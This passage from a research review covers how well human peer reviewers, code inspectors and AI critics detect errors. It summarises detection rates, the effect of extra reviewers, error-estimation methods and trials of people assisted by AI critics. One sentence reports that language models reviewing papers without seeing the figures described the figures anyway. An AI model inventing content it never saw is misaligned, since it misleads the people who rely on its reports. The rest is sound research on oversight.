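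A stricter criterion means more misses but fewer false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a hit rate of 58% when half of the images had a target and 40% when 10% did, while false alarms fell from 2% to 0.4% of the images without a target. At the lower prevalence, about 92% of the targets people reported were real, compared with about 76% if they had kept their hit and false-alarm rates from the higher prevalence. This trade is reasonable if a false alarm is about as bad as a miss, but missing a cancer or a serious flaw in a safety analysis is usually worse than a false alarm.

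### From images to text

Reviewers of text may behave like people searching images, but this is an inference, and the two tasks differ in several ways. For example, a paper with 14 errors is more like one image with 14 targets than a series of images, and a reviewer who has found a few errors may stop looking.

Feedback could matter too. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, so their criterion might shift less. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, they instead widen a category as examples of it become rarer. A reviewer who finds few serious errors might similarly begin to treat small faults as serious.

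The best direct evidence for a base-rate effect in reading comes from research on the Moses illusion. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) varied how many questions contained an error and found that people caught a larger share of the errors when errors were more common. However, the experiment used short questions, and its participants weren't expert reviewers.

If expert reviewers respond in the same way, experiments that plant many errors in one document, as the migraine and BMJ studies did, overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work. Biro's experiment may also overstate it, but by less. We can't scale the results down by the ratio from the visual search experiments, because nobody knows how large the effect is for papers, and early stopping biases the results in the opposite direction.

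Adding planted errors to ordinary work might help reviewers catch real ones, because errors would no longer seem rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested a version of this with images, by mixing in trials with known targets and telling people afterwards how they had done. People missed fewer real targets, but the benefit depended on how often the same type of target had appeared in the added trials. Planted arithmetic mistakes might therefore do little to help reviewers notice omissions.

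### Can editors pick or train better reviewers?

An editor might hope to catch more errors by choosing senior or well-trained reviewers. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) tested whether seniority and training predict good reviews at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They compared 306 reviewers' survey answers about their background with the scores, from 1 to 5, that editors had given their 2,856 reviews.

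Academic rank, training in critical appraisal or statistics, and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers who worked in university-run hospitals did somewhat better, as did those who had finished their training less than ten years before. Reviewers who sat on an ethics board did slightly worse. Given one acceptable review and one unacceptable one, the researchers' model, which combined all these factors, would pick out the acceptable one only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

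The journal's policy may have weakened these relationships. The journal stopped using reviewers who regularly scored 1 or 2, and only about 7% of the reviews in the study scored that low. If it had already dropped most of the poorly trained reviewers, training would seem to matter less than it does. But the policy would not fully explain the weak relationships, because the model was just as bad at separating excellent reviews from satisfactory ones.

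Earlier studies differ on how well reviewers' characteristics predict the quality of their reviews. According to Callaham and Tercier, Black and colleagues found that BMJ reviewers who were under 40 or trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these characteristics explained only 2% of the variation in quality. The time reviewers said they had spent didn't predict quality. In another study, of 201 internists, a reviewer had an 87% chance of writing a good review if they were under 40, came from a top institution, didn't know who the authors were and were personally known to the editor. Reviewers who met none of these conditions had a 7% chance. But only 4% of the reviewers met all four, and editors may have given generous ratings to people they knew.

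All of these are correlations, but *Annals* also ran randomised trials of ways to improve its reviewers, summarised in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012). Reviewers who received written feedback and the editor's score did not improve. Neither did those who attended workshops, although the workshops were popular.

Houry and colleagues suspected that these efforts had been too brief and general, so they paired new reviewers with mentors, who were volunteers from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers. Each pair was asked to discuss the newcomer's first three reviews by phone or email. The 24 mentored reviewers scored an average of 3.5 and the 22 others 3.4. The researchers concluded that mentoring did not help, but the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.6, and the BMJ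 researchers had considered a difference of 0.4 on a five-point scale large enough to matter to an editor. The mentoring was also light, averaging 2.6 contacts over the three reviews, and more intensive mentoring might help more.

Bruce and colleagues pooled the trials of reviewer training, including the one at the BMJ, and found no effect on the quality of reviews, although results varied a lot between trials. Adding a statistician as a reviewer worked better, raising the quality of the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98) in two small trials at *Medicina Clínica*. This fits Cantor and Marsh's finding that people catch more errors in their own subject, and it suggests that editors should match reviewers to the errors they are worried about instead of seeking good general reviewers.

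Nearly all of this research measures editors' ratings of reviews or the quality of the revised paper, not how many errors reviewers found. An editor who hasn't noticed an error can't mark a review down for missing it. Ratings also reflect other qualities, such as useful advice to authors, and editors agree only modestly on them (Proctor, Dada and colleagues, 2023, *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*).

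Training or other changes to review can affect how many errors reviewers find without similarly affecting how editors rate their reviews, and vice versa. The BMJ's training helped reviewers find more major errors but raised editors' ratings by too little to matter. Telling reviewers that others would learn their names improved ratings slightly in Bruce's analysis, but reviewers in Godlee's experiment who had to sign their reports found no more errors than the rest. So the fact that workshops and mentoring didn't raise ratings is only weak evidence that they don't improve error detection. Proctor and colleagues recommend longer training that tests reviewers on manuscripts with known errors, which would measure detection directly.

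### How strong is the evidence for each predictor?

| Predictor | Effect on errors caught | Type of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail closely resembles the right one | Fewer | Experiments | Strong for trivia questions, untested for long documents |
| Error is an omission | Unclear | No direct comparison with other errors | Weak |
| Reader knows the subject | More, but many still missed | Comparison of graduate students across two subjects | Moderate |
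| Payment for right answers | Little change | Experiments | Moderate, on trivia questions |
| Text is easy to read | Possibly fewer | Small experiments with undergraduates | Weak for experts |
| Errors are rare | Fewer | Experiments | Strong for images, limited for text |
| Paper has a positive result | About half as many reported | Randomised trial with 210 reviewers | Moderate |
| Author has a good reputation | Probably fewer | Interviews and surveys of mathematicians | Weak |
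| Work has an AI label | Slightly less correction of harsh marks | Randomised experiment with teachers | Moderate, but didn't count errors noticed |
| More time spent | Slightly more | Correlation | Weak |
| BMJ training | Up to one more in nine, with a smaller gain later | Randomised trial | Moderate |
| Workshops, feedback or mentoring at *Annals* | Unknown, with no clear gain in ratings | Randomised trials | Weak, because nobody counted errors |
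| Academic rank and past training | Unknown, with almost no relation to ratings | Correlation | Weak, because nobody counted errors |
| Checklist | Unknown, with no clear gain in the final paper | Two randomised trials at one journal | Weak |
| Added statistician | Probably more, since the final paper improved | Two randomised trials at one journal | Weak to moderate |

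## What detection rate is realistic, and how much do extra reviewers add?

Editors can't use any of these predictors to work out how many errors a particular reviewer will catch, but the experiments together give a rough average. Most of the detection rates so far come from medicine. Software is a useful comparison because since the 1970s engineers have measured how well people find faults in programs, and a written specification usually defines what counts as a fault.

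### Programmers who found more than half

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers from NASA and the Computer Sciences Corporation search for faults in three programs of 147 to 365 lines. Most of the faults were the original programmers' own mistakes, and the rest were planted. Each participant checked one program by reading the code, another by running it on inputs chosen from the specification (functional testing), and the third by running it on inputs that together executed every statement (structural testing).

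On average they found 49.8% of the faults. The readers found about 60%, which is 16 percentage points more than the average for the two kinds of testing and roughly twice the rate for journal reviewers.

The programmers only had to look for faults, and they spent an average of 2.75 hours on each short program. The readers followed a set procedure in which they worked out what each small piece of code did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole program, and compared this with the specification. A reviewer of a clinical trial, by contrast, has no document that states exactly what the paper should contain.

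Across the professionals and 42 students who did similar tasks, readers found 56% of the faults in which a programmer had left something out and 54% of those in which the existing code was wrong. Omissions may have been no harder to find because readers could compare the code with the specification and see that a function was missing.

The testers reported only 70% of the faults that showed up in the output of their own tests. Individual testers found anywhere from none to all of the faults in a program. Years of experience correlated only weakly with the number of faults found (0.22), and time spent did not correlate with it.

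### The rates side by side

These studies give a rate for one person working alone, although they did not all count the same thing.

| Study | Reader and material | What counted as a catch | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee | BMJ reviewers, one paper | Commenting on a planted weakness | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | *Annals* reviewers, one invented trial | Reporting a planted major error | 34% |
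| Schroter and colleagues | BMJ reviewers, three papers | Reporting a planted major error | 29% to 33% |
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians, AI-drafted replies | Correcting a planted error before sending | 33% |
| Cole and colleagues | Published researchers who took at least the median time, one article | Noticing a natural discrepancy | 11.5% |
| Estimate from Lamport's count | Mathematics referees, submitted papers | Catching a paper with a serious error | 13% to 23% |
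| Basili and Selby | Professional programmers, code | Reporting a fault, usually a natural one | About 60% |

The mathematics figure is the least reliable. It also counts papers instead of errors, so a referee has three chances to catch a paper with three serious errors.

An expert who reads a document once under ordinary conditions probably catches 15% to 50% of the serious errors, with 30% as the best single guess. That guess comes from the four medical experiments with planted errors, where detection rates were all between 25% and 34%. The range given here is wider because all four experiments share some weaknesses. The experimenters chose the errors and probably made them more common than they are in ordinary work.

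The lower end of the range is based on natural errors, although Cole's 11.5% is probably too low for a normal review, which takes longer. The upper end is based on the programmers' 60%, reduced because most reviewers have neither a specification nor a set procedure. The range is for an average over many reviewers and kinds of error, so a particular reviewer can easily fall outside it.

There are two reasons to think the true rate is above 30%. Reviewers who stop early when listing errors notice more than they report. Reviewers told to hunt for errors should also do better than those reading for general quality, but the kind of instruction matters. Cole's team told its readers to look for discrepancies, and most still found none.

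Reviewers seem to catch more faults when their instructions are more specific. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta asked 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies to inspect two software specifications that contained only natural faults. Giving reviewers a procedure for finding one particular class of fault produced a higher detection rate than giving them a general checklist. The checklist was no better than letting reviewers use their own methods.

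Extra time may help less than expected. In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi gave some student teams 20 minutes to check a two-page specification and others 40 minutes, and the results were about the same. Extra time probably matters most to reviewers who would otherwise not finish the document.

There are other reasons to expect a lower rate. Serious errors are rarer in ordinary work, which probably makes reviewers miss more of them. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites an argument by Musa and colleagues that faults like those that occur naturally are difficult to invent, and that the invented ones are much easier to find.

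The planted errors also included some relatively easy ones, such as biased randomisation, so the lower half of the range is more realistic for subtle errors alone. An author who deliberately hides an error could push the rate below 15% by choosing a kind that reviewers seldom catch. None of the studies in the table tested reviewers against such an author.

### What is a clean review worth?

Suppose that 20% of documents contain an error, and that a reviewer catches a third of these errors and never flags a sound document. Out of 300 documents, 60 contain an error. The reviewer catches 20 of them and passes the other 280 documents, of which 40 are faulty. A document that passes still has a 14% chance of containing an error, compared with 20% before the review.

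The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the review, the odds of an error are 1 to 4. A clean review multiplies them by the share of errors the reviewer misses, here two thirds, so they become 1 to 6, or a one-in-seven chance.

| Detection rate | Chance of an error after a clean review, if it was 20% before | If it was 5% before |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.5% | 4.3% |
| 33% | 14.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 2.6% |
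| 90% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

At any realistic detection rate, a review that finds no errors is weak evidence that a document is sound. If a document has a 20% chance of containing an error before review, the reviewer would have to catch 96% of errors for such a review to lower that chance to 1%.

False alarms make a pass slightly less reassuring. If the reviewer also flags a tenth of the sound documents, 24 fewer documents pass, which reduces the total from 280 to 256. The 40 faulty documents that still pass then make up 16% of that total.

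The more errors a document contains, the more likely a reviewer is to find at least one, but the less likely they are to find them all. Suppose a document has four errors and the reviewer has a one-in-three chance of catching each. The reviewer will find at least one 80% of the time, but all four only about 1% of the time, so an author who corrects everything on the reviewer's list will almost always leave an error behind.

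A reviewer's confidence may not help much either. After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professional programmers what share of the faults they thought they had found. The average answer was 75%, but they had found only 50%. The code readers' estimates were still strongly correlated with their results (0.79), while the functional testers' estimates were unrelated to how many faults they had found. However, Briand and colleagues cite a later study in which the typical reviewer's estimate was accurate.

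### How much do extra reviewers add?

The obvious way to raise a low detection rate is to add reviewers. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching any given error, regardless of what the others catch, two reviewers would together catch 51% of the errors on average, three would catch 66% and ten would catch 97%.

This assumes that all the errors are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that each reviewer catches half of the errors 60% of the time and that nobody ever catches the other half. One reviewer still finds 30% on average, but three together find only 47%, because the second and third mostly find the same easy errors again. No number of reviewers can find more than 50%. This happens even if the reviewers don't talk to each other or think alike, as long as some errors are much harder to find than others. Whether they are can't be determined from a single reviewer's average.

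Each additional clean review is also less informative. If a document starts with a 20% chance of containing an error, three clean reviews lower that chance to 8% when all errors are equally hard to find. If half of errors are impossible to find, three clean reviews lower it only to 12%, and a hundred lower it only to 11%.

Experiments with many teams suggest that errors differ a lot in how hard they are to find. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, planted faults in a software specification for a railway control system and gave it to nine teams of three final-year students. According to Kantorowitz and colleagues, one team found 35.1% of the faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8%. If all the faults had been equally hard to find, nine such teams would have found 98%.

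Kantorowitz and colleagues got similar results at the Technion in Israel with a specification for a costume shop's computer system. One team found 38.9% of the 18 planted faults on average, and seven teams together found 83.3%. In one of these experiments, all seven teams missed the same three faults. First-year students did worse. One team found 20% to 23% of the faults, and seven or eight teams together found about 60%.

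They fitted a simple model to these results, in which the chance that a team finds a fault falls steadily from 90% for the easiest fault to zero, and some faults are beyond every team. In this model, an unlimited number of final-year teams would find about 80% of the faults, and an unlimited number of first-year teams about 60%. These ceilings are approximate, since seven teams had already passed 80% on the costume-shop specification. More knowledgeable reviewers therefore seem to raise the ceiling, which extra reviewers of the same kind can't do.

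Findings from students may also hold for professionals. Porter and Votta ran their experiment on 48 graduate students before repeating it with professionals at Lucent. Detection rates differed between the two groups, but nearly all the statistical tests came out the same way.

Lowering the model's ceiling to two thirds gives one reviewer a 30% detection rate, so the model can be compared with the two simpler cases.

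| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | Half found 60% of the time, half never | Difficulty rises steadily, a third never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 48% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 54% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 60% |

When errors differ in difficulty, the second reviewer adds 12 percentage points to the detection rate and the third adds five or six. The next seven together add between three and 12. A column in Communications of the ACM recommends two or three reviewers for software and cites a 1997 experiment in which four were no more effective than two. Three reviewers may still be worth paying for if a missed error is expensive, but expecting them to catch 66% of errors would be a mistake.

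Reviewers should probably read separately before they compare notes. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978), 59 experienced professionals used seven methods to test a small program. The methods that did best on both errors found and cost had pairs of people test the program independently and then pool their findings.

A meeting doesn't clearly improve on combining the reviewers' lists. Porter and Votta found that teams noticed some new faults in meetings but failed to report about as many that a member had found beforehand. But the 1997 experiment found that inspections with meetings did 30% better.

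Adding someone who checks in a different way may help more than adding another reader. In Basili and Selby's study, code readers found 47% of the faults in how parts of a program interacted, while functional testers, who ran the program, found 31%. The testers did better on faults that sent a program down the wrong path, finding 67% compared with the readers' 43%. A fault that most readers would miss may therefore be fairly easy to find by running the program. Similarly, a second reader of a clinical trial may overlook the same wrong percentage as the first, while someone who recalculates the tables would find it.

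### Estimating how many errors remain

When two people review the same document separately, the overlap between their lists of errors helps estimate how many errors they both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. Software engineers began applying the method to inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

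If one reviewer finds 10 errors, another finds 8, and 4 errors are on both lists, the second reviewer has found 40% of the first reviewer's errors. Assume that the second reviewer also found 40% of all the errors in the document. Then the 8 errors on the second list are 40% of the total, which must be 20:

10 × 8 / 4 = 20

Together the reviewers have found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different errors, so an estimated 6 remain.

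This estimate assumes that the errors the first reviewer found are no easier to find than the rest. They usually are easier, which is partly why the first reviewer found them. The second reviewer will therefore catch a larger share of them than of all the errors in the document, and the estimated total will be too low.

Comparing two reviewers' lists can greatly underestimate the number of errors, because errors that no reviewer ever finds have no effect on the lists. Suppose a document has 20 errors, 10 of which each reviewer finds 60% of the time and 10 of which nobody finds. On average, each reviewer finds 6 errors and 3.6 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 6 × 6 / 3.6 = 10. Together the reviewers have found 8.4 different errors, so they would conclude that they had found 84% of the errors when they had found only 42%.

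If reviewers discuss the document while reading it, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Having each reviewer look for a different kind of error reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high, although this practice improved detection at Lucent. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded comments describe the same error, since a missed match inflates the estimate.

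Briand and colleagues tested the method on inspections by software professionals at NASA. The professionals inspected four requirements documents, each in two versions, with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers combined the reviewers' lists into groups of different sizes and compared each group's estimate with the true number of defects. Estimates from a method with the same assumptions as the simple formula were typically 45% too low for two reviewers and 34% too low for three.

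They also tried methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. They recommended one of these, the jackknife, for groups of four or more experienced reviewers. With only two reviewers, its estimates were typically 52% too low, which is worse than the simpler method. With fewer than four reviewers, no method met their standard of a typical error within 20%.

Other researchers found the same weaknesses. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the low estimates to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet. Wohlin, Petersson and colleagues (2001), in *Defect content estimation for two reviewers*, warn that reliable estimates are difficult or even impossible with few reviewers. Most journals use only a few, and many mathematics journals use just one, which makes the method unusable.

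Because the estimates are usually too low, Briand and colleagues tried scaling each one by a correction based on the average error on the other documents. This brought the typical error across all the documents close to zero, but it also magnified the random differences between estimates. For the jackknife with two reviewers, the variance rose by a factor of 3.7. Some documents still had estimates that were far too low, and others now had estimates that were far too high. An editor with two reviewers would do better to leave the estimate uncorrected and treat it as a rough minimum.

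Planting errors is another way to estimate how many remain. In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed adding artificial faults to a program before testing it. If the testers find half of the artificial faults and 12 real ones, the program probably started with about 24 real faults, and 12 are left. This doesn't require a second reviewer, but it works only if the artificial faults are as hard to find as the real ones. Musa and colleagues argue that they are easier to find. If so, the testers will have found less than half of the real faults, and more than 12 will remain.

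## Do AI critics help people find more errors?

Extra reviewers add little if they miss the same errors as the first one, so it may help to add a reviewer that works differently, such as an AI critic. An *AI critic* is an AI system that looks for errors in a text and reports them to a person. Critics are cheap enough to run on every document, but a person still has to decide which of their reports are right. A critic may therefore help people less than its own detection rate suggests.

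### What critics catch alone

In March and June 2026, Litvak tested AI systems on the psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its reasoning setting on high, caught 71 for about 30 cents per paper. All the systems together caught 93, missing only the seven omissions described earlier. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

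Newer models did not always catch more errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, while the older Opus 4.6 caught 59. Litvak warns that differences of a few errors mean little. Opus 4.8 also made fewer comments, 227 compared with 310.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got almost the same best result in other subjects. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and tested six models that were current in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when prompted once to review the whole paper, and 71.6% when run inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program that has a model read one passage at a time and keep a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. Together, the six models caught 83.3%.

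With OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 caught 85.2% of the errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47.3% of small edits to equations and numbers, such as a flipped sign. The lower figure is surprising because James Zou, a computer scientist interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), considers AI strongest on objective inconsistencies that anyone can check. Perhaps small edits are harder to catch because a flipped sign conflicts only with the derivation around it, while a false claim usually conflicts with several other passages. Some of the small edits may also not have been errors. Nguyen's team examined 40 planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be clearly valid, and most of the doubtful ones were changes to numbers or empirical claims.

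An AI model wrote these errors, so they may be the kinds that AI models easily notice. The benchmark *SciReview* avoids this problem by using errors written by experts in each field.

Other experiments produced much lower rates. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models plant 713 errors in papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims. The researchers then asked five models from 2025 to list the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, but its top ten guesses included the right passage only 39.1% of the time.

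In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) planted flaws in the logic connecting papers' results to their claims. The flaws had no significant effect on AI-written reviews. But according to Xi and colleagues, who cite a 2025 version of the study, Dycke and Gurevych measured how much the reviews focused on the paper's soundness. That measure could stay the same even if some reviews mentioned the flaw.

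In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) later counted how many of these planted flaws AI reviews identified. The system they trained from small open models identified 27%, and the best alternative they tested identified 21%.

### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the variation comes from the choice of model. When Nguyen's team tested models on the same errors with the same program, Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 33.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.6%. Developers have released stronger models since June 2026, so the best critics can probably do better now.

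How subtle the errors are also matters, as Litvak found when the first batch proved too easy.

A third factor is how many guesses a system gets. When Xi and colleagues counted only GPT-5's top three guesses, its detection rate fell from 39.1% to 19.2%. But the extra guesses require more checking per error found. If GPT-5 always made ten guesses, a person would have to read about 16 passages for each planted error found by the first three, and about 35 for each one found by the other seven.

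The commercial tool Reviewer3 reports only the few problems it ranks as most important, which probably explains much of its low detection rate in Litvak's test and in Nguyen's, where it caught 26.5% of errors. But making more comments doesn't guarantee catching more errors. When run in OpenAIReview on a separate set of papers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made similar numbers of comments, yet Opus caught 68.1% of the planted errors, about twice as many as Flash-Lite.

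Finally, an AI system asked for a review may not look very hard for errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) tested this with 145 errors planted in 55 machine-learning manuscripts. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. A one-sentence instruction to verify the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%.

The papers, errors and models were the same in both cases, so the instruction must have caused the improvement. But the instruction told the models to compare numbers in the abstract with the results, and descriptions of figures with the figures, and many of the errors were in those places. An instruction that gave no hint about where to look might have helped less. Alharbi also tested only two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which were already more than a year old. When the models reviewed papers without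 seeing the figures, half of their reviews described the figures anyway.

Other experiments also suggest that what an AI is asked to do affects its reviews. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them but did better when asked to look for errors. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) reports that adding a separate error-detection step made AI reviews stricter.

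| Experiment | Model or system | Task | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | GPT-5.5, June 2026 | Review psychology papers | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, 2026 | Check papers passage by passage | 71.6% |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5, 2025 | Name ten suspicious passages | 39.1% |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5, 2025 | Name three suspicious passages | 19.2% |
| Fang and colleagues | ProReviewer, 2026 | Write a review | 27% |
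| Alharbi | Two older open models | Write a review, with an instruction to verify | 22.2% |
| Alharbi | Two older open models | Write a review | 12.1% |

The 71% at the top of this table is higher than the 30% or so that medical reviewers caught, but this doesn't show that AI critics are now better than experts, because the people and the AI systems looked for different errors in different papers. Nobody knows how many of Litvak's errors a psychologist would have caught, or how many of the BMJ's errors GPT-5.5 would catch. A fair comparison has to give experts and AI critics the same errors, and it should count their false alarms too.

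### Errors that nobody planted

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that errors from real manuscripts preserve the problems that occur in practice. In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi and four colleagues used GPT-5 to check published machine-learning papers for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. A second pass by GPT-5 removed reports that looked like false alarms. The researchers then examined all 316 mistakes that the checker had reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

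The precision is probably lower for papers in general. The researchers drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, and these may contain more real errors than most papers. They also judged for themselves whether the reports were correct, instead of asking independent experts.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The researchers considered 86 of them potentially serious, so a person who read every report would read nearly four for each of these. The checker had marked 62 of the 86 as serious, so someone who read only the reports marked as serious to save time would have missed the other 24.

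All 263 mistakes were in papers that had passed peer review, so the checker found errors that the usual process had left in. But this doesn't show that it is better than the reviewers, because any errors that they caught and the authors fixed were no longer there for it to find. The checker also missed 40% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers planted in copies of five of their own papers.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of the same 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

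| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more likely to be important. This may be partly because the researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. The human reviewers had no limit and made an average of nearly nine, so their reviews had more room for minor points.

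No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the AI criticisms, and roughly four in five of these were correct. The three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, although this too might have been higher without the limit. The AI reviewers also repeated one another much more than the human reviewers did. A journal that used only AI reviews would therefore miss many of the points that human reviewers raise.

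Because no one planted errors in these papers, the study measures precision and not detection rates.

### What happens when people use a critic

OpenAI researchers ran an early experiment on this question (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). They asked paid workers to summarize short stories and articles and to include in each summary a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect. Other workers then listed every problem they could find in the summaries, some with the help of up to eight criticisms written by an AI model.

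| | Without AI criticisms | With AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Workers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported problems that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid problems reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The AI criticisms helped the workers a lot and slowed them only slightly. Even with this help, they missed the planted flaw more than half the time. The share of reported problems that were valid hardly changed, but the workers reported more problems in total, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

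*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), another OpenAI study, examined reviews of computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, choosing bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did.

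This comparison is fair because the people and the models looked for the same bugs. It doesn't show that the models could beat the best programmers, and McAleese and colleagues think some people could have outperformed the models. In their view, the contractors' rate was lower mainly because the contractors wrote fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries well enough.

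The researchers gave some contractors CriticGPT's comments as a starting point, this time on code with bugs that other contractors had found in ordinary work. These contractors wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone, and they reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did. However, their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly made the reviews more precise.

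McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to recheck the answer with the criticism in view, and in 24% of these cases people agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a criticism, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

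The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these probably contained more errors than the rest. Some people may also have accepted wrong criticisms. The gap between 24% and 6% therefore doesn't mean that a critic makes people four times as good at spotting errors. Still, the critic helped people find serious problems in answers that had already passed a human check, which is what an overseer would want from it.

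Not every experiment found a benefit. In the 2024 code-review experiment described earlier, developers who started from a ChatGPT review did not find a larger number of serious faults than those who worked unaided. The experiment had only 29 developers, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. It also used a general chatbot instead of a model trained to criticise code, although in the OpenAI study even ordinary ChatGPT caught more bugs than the contractors.

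A much larger trial took place at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly chose about half of the conference's reviews to receive AI feedback, and 18,946 received it. The system, built on the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commented on the reviews, not the papers. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed them to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks.

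Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which considered the updated reviews clearer and more informative. But the designers deliberately kept the system from suggesting new criticisms, and the trial didn't measure how many errors reviewers found. The feedback might have reduced false alarms, since a reviewer who reads an overlooked passage may withdraw a mistaken objection. The trial mainly shows that some busy reviewers will act on well-timed AI comments.

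### The cost of checking a critic's reports

When a reviewer uses an AI critic, part of their job changes from finding errors to judging reports of errors, which is often easier. A reviewer who is told that a percentage in a table doesn't match the text can check it in seconds, even if they would never have noticed the mismatch. A complaint that a method doesn't suit the research question can take much longer to check, and wrong complaints can take as long as correct ones.

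In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms. Two scientists separately judged 908 of these, so each judgement took about seven minutes on average. At that speed, checking every comment from the systems in Litvak's test would take hours per paper.

| System | Comments per paper | Planted errors caught per paper, out of 10 | Time to check all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
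| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 51 | 7.1 | 6.0 hours |
| Refine.ink | 31 | 5.7 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 5.2 | 2.6 hours |
| Reviewer3 | 13 | 3.0 | 1.5 hours |

An editor or author could dismiss many of these comments much faster, and some that match no planted error would still be useful. Even so, checking the AI review, which costs 30 cents to produce, could take most of a working day. Someone with only two hours may be better off with a less thorough critic.

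False alarms become a bigger burden when errors are rare. Suppose a critic catches 70% of serious errors and raises ten false alarms per document. If every document contains one serious error, the person reads about 14 false alarms for each real error the critic catches. If only one document in 20 contains a serious error, they read about 286. The experiments on visual search suggest that people in this position would demand more evidence before accepting a report, and so would reject more correct ones.

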